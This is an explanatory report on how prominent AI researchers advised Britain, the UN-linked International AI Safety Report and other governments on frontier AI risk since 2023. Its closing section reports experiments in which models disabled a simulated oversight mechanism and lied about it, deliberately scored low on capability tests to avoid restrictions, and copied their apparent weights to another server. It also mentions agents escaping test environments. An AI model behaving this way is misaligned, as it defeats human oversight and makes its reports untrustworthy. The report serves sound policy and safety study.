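# How leading deep-learning researchers have advised governments on frontier AI risk since 2023

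## Who the researchers are and how they reach governments

Since 2023 a small group of senior computer scientists has advised governments and international bodies on the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several of them invented the methods behind those systems. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto have warned that the technology could lead to catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with them, thinks such warnings are badly overstated. Other important figures are Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Paul Christiano, who worked on training language models at OpenAI and later took a job in the US government. Between them they have advised Britain, the United States, California, the European Union, Canada, China and the United Nations. It is much less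 clear how much difference their advice made than how often officials asked for it.

### Deep learning and frontier AI

Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models, trains many-layered neural networks on data. A neural network is a web of simple processing units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Programmers give the network examples rather than writing rules for the task, and an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the layers detect useful patterns. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of image recognition, where the first layers detect edges and basic shapes and deeper layers combine these into faces.

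To build a chatbot, developers first train a network on vast amounts of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Then they refine it, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The result is a general-purpose model that can write, translate, program and do much else. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of developers small.

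Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that alarmed many people in the spring of 2023, is now far behind the frontier. Frontier AI risk means severe harm that such models could cause or enable, chiefly by helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or through loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. People worry about loss of control partly because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, so developers cannot read it off the code. To remove a behaviour they dislike, they have to train or filter it away and then test whether that worked.

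### Where their authority comes from

When Hinton started graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, most of the field regarded neural networks as a dead end. He recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* that people thought he was "completely crazy" for working on them. Attitudes had hardly improved when Bengio and LeCun entered graduate school in the 1980s. Hinton helped develop backpropagation, the algorithm that traces an error at the output back through the layers to work out which connections to change. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detector across a whole image. Bengio came up with word embeddings, which represent each word as a pattern of activity in the network, letting a machine work with meanings. The doubts mostly ended in 2012, when Hinton and two students won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

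All three received the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, jointly with John Hopfield of Princeton. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024) cites discoveries "that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Hinton's share was for the Boltzmann machine, a network that uses tools from statistical physics to learn the characteristic features of its training examples.

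These honours are good evidence that a person understands how the systems learn, but weaker evidence that they can predict what the systems will be able to do in ten years. In 2019 Bengio told Communications of the ACM that human-level AI might take "a very long time"; four years later he expected it within 5 to 20 years. A Turing Award is almost no evidence that someone knows what a legislature should do. Officials also cannot use the award to settle the argument over danger, because its three winners disagree, and surveys of the wider field find a broad spread of opinion too.

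### How the subject reached politics in spring 2023

Bengio changed his mind gradually. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recounts reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of advanced AI, and accepting its argument without feeling that it was urgent. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, probably from more computing power, longer training or better data rather than a change in underlying design. Bengio had also spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks that might close the remaining gap in deliberate reasoning. With that in mind, he began to doubt his estimate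 that human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away, and he cut it to 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

Hinton argued that digital machines can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people can, since human speech carries only about 39 bits per second. He reasoned that if machines ever work on the principles behind human intelligence, they will therefore soon exceed it. Bengio also worried about a more immediate risk, that a person with little skill or money could retrain a harmless model for malicious ends.

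He signed the open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It also called for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, independent audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no general pause followed.

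Hinton did not sign the call for a pause. He told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", according to Fortune (2023), although he thought the existential risk was close enough to deserve hard work and a lot of resources now. At the start of May he announced that he had left Google to speak freely. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes him admitting that he, like most people, had thought machines smarter than humans were "way off".

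Some researchers objected within days. In an Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) ran on 3 May, Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, complained that Hinton was overlooking existing harms, such as discrimination and hate speech, and had not spoken up about them when he had power at Google. Aidan Gomez, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the network design behind ChatGPT), said talk of extinction harmed practical policy work. Bengio was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, but doubted that telling people they were doomed would help.

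On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio as signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Unlike the March letter, the statement contained no request for a pause or a law, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign.

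LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that machines would not outsmart people for many years and that engineers would make them safe, as they had done with jet engines (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He still dismissed the threat in October 2026, when he told Forlini that the year's incidents of AI agents breaking out of their test environments came from bad design and were "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

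### Researchers with companies

This report covers advisers known for machine-learning research, whatever they do now. They include scientists who run companies, such as Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI researcher who heads Anthropic. The report excludes executives with no research record, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, although governments also listen to them.

Most of the prominent researchers have had commercial ties. LeCun worked for Meta throughout the debates of 2023 and has since founded a company, AMI Labs. Hinton and two students sold their start-up to Google in 2013 for $44 million, and he then worked there for a decade. In 2023 he was also an investor in Cohere, the AI company that Gomez runs. Bengio never took a job with a technology giant, though he was advising Microsoft in 2019. He is now co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to develop trustworthy AI as an alternative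 to the companies' models. In CBS News' *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he calls for a halt to building ever more capable systems. Even as a nonprofit, LawZero can make its case more easily if governments share his alarm.

A commercial interest could bias advice toward either overstating or dismissing AI risk. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. The suspicion has some basis, since a warning that a product could end the world also implies that the product is very powerful. Strict rules can also suit a large company that can afford to follow them. But a company that expects rules to slow it down gains when a famous employee tells officials that the danger is imaginary. Commercial interests should therefore be stated each time, for optimists and pessimists alike, and the arguments should still be judged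 on their merits.

### Six channels

The least formal channel for advising governments is private consultation, in which an official calls a scientist or invites one in. The adviser can be blunt and can get a hearing before the department has settled on a position, but hardly any record survives for later study. Days after leaving Google, Hinton said that the White House and Senator Bernie Sanders were among those who had asked for his advice. Royle (2023) reported in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* that Hinton, who said "I'm not a policy guy," had no simple solution to give them.

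Scientists who testify to a legislature put their recommendations on a dated public record, which lawmakers and journalists can quote for years. However, the lawmakers choose the questions and often invite another witness who disagrees. Bengio, for example, testified to the US Senate in July 2023.

Researchers who sit on an advisory board can advise a government for longer than those who testify at a hearing. They may see draft plans and can raise the same objection more than once, although officials can still ignore it. Bengio joined the advisory board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023.

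Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises the evidence for policymakers without recommending policies. The chair can still influence which risks get a chapter and how firmly the text describes the evidence for them. The 2026 edition drew on reviewers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

Bengio was one of the chairs who drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Drafting rules gives an adviser the most direct influence over the wording that companies will have to work with. Companies and governments push back on the drafts and can bargain over every phrase, but a scientist who writes the text can turn a general concern into a specific duty.

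Researchers can also take a government job, which comes with staff, a budget and sometimes access to unreleased models, none of which an outside adviser has. They then answer to political superiors and can lose their posts when those superiors lose theirs. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test frontier models and study their risks. Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute in 2025.

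Bengio is the researcher in four of these examples, so when a government takes a position close to his, it is hard to tell which channel influenced it.

### Telling influence from access

A scientist has influence when their advice changes a decision. They can have plenty of access and prominence without it. On 4 May 2023, while the press was reporting that the White House wanted Hinton's advice, the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were due there to discuss the safety of their products. If a policy follows a week like that, several people can claim credit for it. Five questions help to assess such claims.

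1. Did the advice come before the decision? Timing can rule influence out, though it cannot prove it. LeCun spoke in Paris against rules that would stall AI development on 13 June 2023, and the European Parliament approved its draft of the AI Act the next day. Whatever effect his views had on European law, that speech came too late to change that vote.

2. Does its content reappear in the text? The more peculiar the content, the better the evidence. A law that requires audits might owe something to the March letter, or to any of the many other people who wanted audits. A distinctive definition or a numerical threshold is easier to trace. The May statement offers very little to look for beyond its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

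3. Do the decision-makers credit it? Ministers have reasons to name a Nobel laureate whether or not they followed the advice, because the name lends weight to a choice they may already have made. An official's account of a plan that changed after a particular conversation is worth more than a line of thanks in a speech.

4. What else could explain the decision? The usual candidates are company lobbying, public opinion, rivalry between countries, a recent accident and plans that officials already had. In May 2023 European lawmakers were speeding up negotiations on AI rules that had begun well before Hinton left Google.

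5. Did the result survive a change of government? Survival shows how deep the support went, more than who started the policy. A body that depends on one minister's enthusiasm for one adviser is likely to go when the minister goes. For the United Nations, which has no government to vote out, the closest equivalent is whether member states keep paying for what they set up.

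## Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

In March 2023 the British government was investing in AI but proposed no separate rules for the most capable models. That month's Budget put about £900 million into computing power, including a new supercomputer. A white paper of 29 March set out five broad principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. By November the same government had hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and announced an institute to test the most capable models. Hinton and Bengio gave their best-known warnings in between, but the dates complicate the idea that scientists changed the government's mind.

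### From the white paper to Bletchley

The government announced the first £100 million for an AI taskforce on 24 April, a week before Hinton revealed that he had left Google. It was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose models that others can adapt. Its main job was to build British AI capability. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), ministers wanted models that could rival ChatGPT, give Britain "sovereign" capabilities and transform fields such as health care. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented the money as a way to speed up British capability, on top of the Budget's spending on computing. Ministers also promised safe and reliable systems, in a passage that Business Connect Magazine reprinted, but mainly so that the public and businesses would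 trust AI enough to adopt it.

So Hinton's resignation cannot have prompted the taskforce or its first £100 million. Bengio had signed the call for a pause a month earlier, but that letter is also an unlikely cause, because the government began by funding a rival to ChatGPT.

Hinton's warnings also included no policy that ministers could adopt. "I'm not sure there is a solution", he told a conference on 3 May, according to ABC News' *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*. On 24 May the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of three AI companies in Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, joined them, but the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists no university scientist. They discussed dangers ranging from disinformation to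 existential threats, and voluntary steps that the laboratories were considering, according to Reuters' *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). Six days later the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction, which all three company heads had signed.

In June the government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chair of the taskforce. It had already decided to hold a summit, since Hogarth said he looked forward to it in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. On 7 September ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk. Twelve days later, in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the minister still described the £100 million in terms of the taskforce's original purpose, helping Britain adopt safe AI.

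Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in a speech on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, reports that the prime minister began with AI's opportunities, then warned that it could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that a superintelligence could cause human extinction, though he saw no cause for alarm yet. Sunak also proposed a global expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. At the summit, on 1 and 2 November, the participating countries commissioned the report that Bengio later chaired.

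### Scientists, company heads and advisers

The taskforce's purpose changed from building models in April to evaluating their dangers by September. Hinton's warnings came during that period, but so did the meeting with the companies and Hogarth's appointment. Neither the minister's September statement nor the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) credits Hinton or Bengio with the change.

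Hogarth is a better candidate. He had written an essay for the Financial Times magazine on the need to "slow down the race to God-like AI", and had said that it would probably take a catastrophe to wake up governments, so the ministers who chose him knew roughly what his views were. As chair he reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, and he had a budget, which gave him far more control over the taskforce's work than any outside professor had. His appointment also suggests that Downing Street already took extreme risks seriously, and the scientists may well have helped bring that about, though the only evidence is the timing.

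Matt Clifford had been involved since April, before Hinton spoke out, when the government asked him to advise on setting up the taskforce. He chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which backs new companies. He then became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit and vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. Holding all these positions meant he could carry an idea from one meeting to the next, unlike a scientist who came in for one conversation.

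The company heads could also offer access to their models. The taskforce wanted to test systems from the inside, and Hogarth reported in September that the leading companies had promised "deep model access", which no university could have supplied. Because the promise was voluntary, it also suited companies that preferred cooperation to a new law. Amodei and Hassabis are researchers as well as executives, and they had publicly sided with Hinton and Bengio on extinction, so the May meeting was not simply a win for business over science.

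The most likely explanation is that famous scientists made it respectable for a prime minister to take up the danger, while Hogarth, Clifford and the companies had more influence on what Britain did about it.

### The board and the first researchers

Of the seven people on the taskforce's advisory board, only Bengio and Christiano were machine-learning researchers. Three came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other two were Clifford and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor and a leader of the medical profession, who brought experience of how AI might affect patients.

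The board was an unusual group, but it suited a taskforce whose first examples of danger were models that get better at writing software, and so at cyberattacks, and models that get better at biology. The government announced the board on the same day as the taskforce's new name, so the board's membership is weak evidence that Bengio or Christiano caused the change of direction, though they may have advised informally before then.

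The lack of staff was a more basic problem. When Hogarth arrived in June, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to join in April. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety. He credited neither of the famous scientists on the board as directly in the progress report, although he was also trying to recruit and had good reason to praise the one researcher who had already come.

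Eleven weeks later Hogarth counted more than 50 years of collective experience in the team. The increase was real, although adding up years makes a small team sound large. Some recruits came from DeepMind and Microsoft, and others from safety organisations such as Redwood Research. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director while keeping his university post. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher, helped plan the research programme before the summit. He worked on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Gal and Krueger were much less famous than Hinton, but they could influence which experiments the government ran.

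### The charge of doom-mongering

Critics suspected that a small circle of "doomers", people preoccupied with extinction, had captured Sunak's agenda, and they could cite the taskforce's choice of partners as evidence. One partner was ARC Evals, which tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. It grew out of a research centre co-founded by Christiano, who sat on the taskforce's board, so part of the taskforce's expertise came from a board member's own circle. Another partner was the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The same few organisations supplied warnings, staff and tests.

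The taskforce leaned towards people who worried about catastrophe, but it did not hire only them. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, was to lead a study of cyber risks at Trail of Bits, a security firm. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined to help design tests of the models' effects on society.

The critics' best evidence came from the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government had founded in 2018. The board's eight independent advisers concentrated on AI that was already in use, such as tools public bodies used to predict welfare fraud. In September 2023 the government closed the board without a public announcement, according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. The board's interim chair was Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor at Cambridge, so ministers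 were dropping one set of AI experts while promoting another. Lawrence called Hogarth's concern with superhuman AI "a misleading framing" and argued that even if one accepted the idea, one still had to ask what regulators should do about it now.

A second member, who spoke anonymously, contrasted the board's minutes and open working methods with the new plan to consult individual experts from a pool. Members were appointed through the standard public appointments process, which had helped make the board independent. Hogarth, who had invested in AI safety ventures, told a House of Lords committee that he was "divesting a load of valuable positions" because of his new role.

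The department replied that the advisers had served fixed terms and that it would now draw on a wider range of people, including some former members. That does not explain why it closed the board so quietly, but the claim that it did so out of fear of extinction is also too strong. A former senior official at the centre told The Record that ministers had been losing interest for years, through four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. Central government had made little use of one of the centre's most developed projects, a standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms. Frontier AI may have drawn attention away from the centre, but the centre was already weak when Hogarth arrived.

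Gill defended Sunak on different grounds, arguing that governments should prepare for unlikely disasters, as Covid had shown, and that Sunak probably meant what he said about the danger, since the summit would win few votes. But Gill also thought that Sunak might look foolish if the risk came to nothing, and that Britain was trying to lead the world before it had settled its own policy.

### The October discussion paper

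Alongside the speech, the government published *Frontier AI*, a paper on what frontier AI could do and how it could go wrong. Eight outside experts reviewed it, including Bengio and Christiano but also Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. According to the acknowledgements, the reviewers only supplied comments, and the paper represented neither their views nor government policy. Readers therefore cannot credit or blame Bengio for any particular sentence.

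The paper sorts the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It covers false information, lost jobs and bias at length, which counts against the complaint that the government had forgotten present harms. It cites surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of machines as capable as people by 2035. It also says that "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect such machines within twenty years and did not share the concern about them. The introduction acknowledges that some experts consider some of the risks overstated. It describes the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would deny people its benefits, which is closer to the government's April argument for the taskforce than to Hinton's view.

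Ministers had not simply adopted the scientists' alarm. Sunak spoke publicly of extinction, while the discussion paper heavily qualified the more extreme possibilities. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, acknowledged that the paper's own tone varied. She told peers in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) that one might call it "a sort of call to arms". She preferred its appendix, which her own office had written and which she thought represented competing opinions impartially.

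When asked for warning signs like those for a pandemic, McLean said that none could exist yet for the catastrophic risks, because nobody had "an engineer's description" of the route from the present to the catastrophe. With swine flu, she could have described every step. The lack of such a description is a serious objection to treating a famous scientist's fear as a forecast, but also a good argument for paying researchers to look for the missing steps. McLean expected the new institute to do so with careful, reproducible experiments.

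Some of the peers' witnesses had made the opposite complaint, that policy had shifted from innovation to risk. McLean denied that the government now cared only about risk. She said it had to balance existing harms, more distant dangers and the benefits of AI, and she was worried about misinformation in the following year's election.

### Researchers as employees

The taskforce's work passed into the AI Safety Institute, which gave researchers a permanent place inside government. Researchers on staff can spend weeks testing a board member's warning that a model might help someone make a weapon. They can also check how an experiment was designed, which an adviser who sees only the results has to take on trust. The taskforce planned for its staff to attack models to expose their weaknesses, retrain them for particular tests and study their inner workings, all with the government's own computing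 power.

To show why that matters, McLean told the Lords committee about an experiment someone had recently shown her. Every treatment was different and none was repeated, so nobody could interpret the results. She noticed the flaw because she had spent years teaching science, not because she knew the subject. She said that few senior civil servants had that kind of background and that regulators struggled to attract and keep people with valuable technical skills. An institute that can hire such people gives ministers someone to check a company's claims about its own product.

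In August 2025 Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to him and to the technology secretary. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) says that she would divide her time between Downing Street and the institute. This gives technical evidence a very direct route to the prime minister, one that doesn't depend on ministers contacting academics.

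Hinton's own advice to Downing Street had less visible effect. In 2024 he told the BBC's Newsnight that people there had consulted him and that he had recommended a universal basic income, a fixed payment to everyone, according to TechSpot. He expected AI to take many mundane jobs and feared that, without government action, the gains would go to the rich. The proposal was distinctive compared with the 2023 warnings, but Britain has not introduced a basic income. Even if it had, Hinton's influence would have been hard to isolate, because others, including Altman, had campaigned for the idea for years. Leading scientists also disagreed about the problem, and LeCun has said that job losses from AI will not be permanent.

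### After Sunak

Sunak lost office in July 2024, when Labour won the general election. The institute survived, under a new name from 2025, and remained in place after Andy Burnham replaced Labour's previous leader as prime minister in July 2026. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its budget at around $80 million a year, roughly eight times the $10 million or so that its American equivalent receives. The autumn 2026 Budget added £500 million for purposes including frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. If the institute had depended on Sunak's enthusiasm, or on his wish for a legacy, it would probably have shrunk by then.

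The scientists and their allies won a lasting research body, but no legal duties for the companies whose models it studies. Britain still has no statute written specifically for frontier AI, and three and a half years after the white paper, the government relies largely on companies to let the institute test their models.

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the parliamentary select committees, that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He meant recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The 2023 discussion paper had raised the prospect that automated research would speed up progress and leave less time to prepare. Burnham now treated it as close. He wanted the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which humans would always keep control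 of AI. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

Burnham's speech to MPs credited lesser-known scientists. He read passages from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which he had received over the weekend from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way, as Self (2026) reports in *Burnham*. The letter drew on years of measurement. The institute had found that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

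This is much stronger evidence of influence than anything from 2023, because the advice came first and the prime minister then repeated its wording and named its source. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions his conversations with the institute and with the heads of AI companies, but not Hinton or Bengio. Two days before the speech, Burnham had questioned Amodei and Hassabis about their research and what governments should do, and he planned to speak to Altman. The same three men had met Sunak in May 2023.

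Events had been pushing him in the same direction. A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and Burnham said the attackers appeared to have used AI. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, Burnham also praised his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, for raising everyone's understanding of the subject, and admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI a minister in the cabinet at all. A plan for the G20 and a new cabinet committee are unlikely to have been worked out in one weekend, so the letter probably strengthened a case Burnham had already decided to make and gave him an authority to quote.

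The measures Burnham announced were milder than the warning. The one bill he promised to pass concerns cybersecurity in essential services and data centres. He asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, so the companies still largely control access to their models. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should not need the companies' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

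## The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's most international advisory role also came out of the Bletchley summit. On its second day, 2 November 2023, the participating governments agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and Britain asked him to chair it. The resulting series, now called the International AI Safety Report, reaches about thirty governments. Because its writers are not allowed to recommend policies, their influence is hard to trace.

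### How the writers produce it

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) said the writers would summarise existing research rather than do their own, identify where more research was needed, finish before the next summit, and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. Twenty-nine countries and the European Union had sent representatives to Bletchley, including the United States and China. The statement introduced Bengio as a Turing Award winner and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, and gave no other reason for choosing him. He was already on the board of Britain's taskforce. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that Britain's agreement to the scientists' "complete independence" had been important to him.

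Bengio led a team of more than 30 writers for the 2026 edition. The two lead writers were Stephen Clare, who works independently, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, France's national computer science institute. About half of the others worked at universities, and the rest mostly at research institutes and think tanks. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then sent a full draft to a panel nominated by governments, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers used the comments where they thought it appropriate. Bengio and colleagues write that the chair and the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content.

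Each participating government or international organisation nominates one member of the panel. The members include scientists and officials. Britain's member in 2024 was Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, and the American member was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. Bengio credited that first panel with helping to shape the report's scope and then commenting on the draft. In 2026 the panel gave only technical feedback.

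The senior advisers in 2026 included Hinton, Russell and Yao, as well as the economist Daron Acemoglu and Narayanan, a critic of AI hype. Christiano advised on the 2024 edition before he joined the US AI Safety Institute. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which could comment on the report's account of their own products but could not veto it.

Britain still has a large role in producing the report. Nine of the fourteen people named in the 2026 secretariat worked at its AI Security Institute, and the other five at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The writers' independence therefore depends partly on a promise by the government that employs most of the support staff. Bengio, the chair, also has an interest in one of the methods the report covers. In one short passage, the 2026 edition includes AI systems that make predictions without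 pursuing goals of their own among promising ways to prevent loss of control. His nonprofit, LawZero, takes this approach.

The rule against recommendations is also less strict than it sounds. Most sections on particular risks end with a passage on challenges for policymakers. According to the passage on loss of control, policymakers will have to decide whether to regulate the access and permissions that AI systems receive. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser and former White House science official, described these passages as "nods to policy" at the Delhi summit in February 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

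### What the climate panel does differently

Sunak had called for something modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Like the IPCC's reports, the AI report summarises published research, relies on a large team of volunteer or seconded experts, and does not tell governments which policy to choose. But no government approves the text of the AI report, whereas member governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, in sessions where the scientists can object to wording that the underlying chapters do not support.

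Line-by-line approval gives the IPCC's summaries political weight, because a delegation that has accepted every sentence will find it awkward to dispute the science at the next negotiation. But one stubborn delegation can hold out for weaker wording, and the whole cycle of assessments takes years. Bengio's team published its first edition six months after Bletchley, whereas a six-year timetable would have run until late 2029.

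The AI report can be produced quickly and without government editing because governments don't have to commit to its findings. A minister who dislikes a finding can therefore treat it as the opinion of Bengio and his colleagues. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, so the report's standing depends much more on one scientist's reputation than the IPCC's does. Because AI changes so quickly, speed is probably worth more than government endorsement, at least while governments are still working out what the systems can do. The trade-off looks worse once governments start negotiating binding rules, because they then need a text that the other side has already accepted.

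### The editions

Britain published the interim edition on 17 May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the executive summary also came out in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit. Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, counts 100 contributing experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, just before the Delhi summit.

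| Edition | Experts | Who nominated the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First, January 2025 | 100 | 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations |
| Second, February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

The totals include advisers and panel members, so "more than 100 experts" does not mean that 100 people wrote the text or agreed with all of it.

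In the autumn of 2025 the team supplemented its yearly report with two shorter updates, the first in October. An opinion piece about the October update argued that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

The interim edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition drops them to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio said the team made the change after extensive consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's new scientific panel. The choice makes sense, because evidence on new dangers is the scarcest and the hardest for governments to assemble themselves. It also brings the report closer to Bengio's own concerns and further from those of critics such as Margaret Mitchell. The report still covers other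 present harms, including fraud, sexual images made without consent, and the effects of AI on jobs and personal autonomy. Nelson said she had stayed involved because of this breadth.

### Loss of control, from 2024 to 2026

The May 2024 interim report mostly described disagreement about loss of control. Its executive summary listed loss of control with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks among the risks that "could emerge" as capabilities advanced, and described researchers as divided over how likely these risks were. It attributed the disagreement partly to different expectations about how quickly AI would advance and what society would do to limit the danger.

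The 2026 International AI Safety Report divided the problem of losing control of AI into parts that researchers could study separately. An AI system would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy the system somewhere with enough access to do damage, such as a cloud computing platform. The report left out what the previous edition had called passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for too many important decisions.

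The International AI Safety Report also described experiments. In one, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In others, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights.

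An instruction to succeed at all costs invites bad behaviour, so these results are weak evidence of how often a model would do the same in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues noted that models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and could not reliably complete important steps towards copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. They concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, although the length of tasks that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

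That conclusion rested on evidence published before December 2025, so it is now a year old and predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments.

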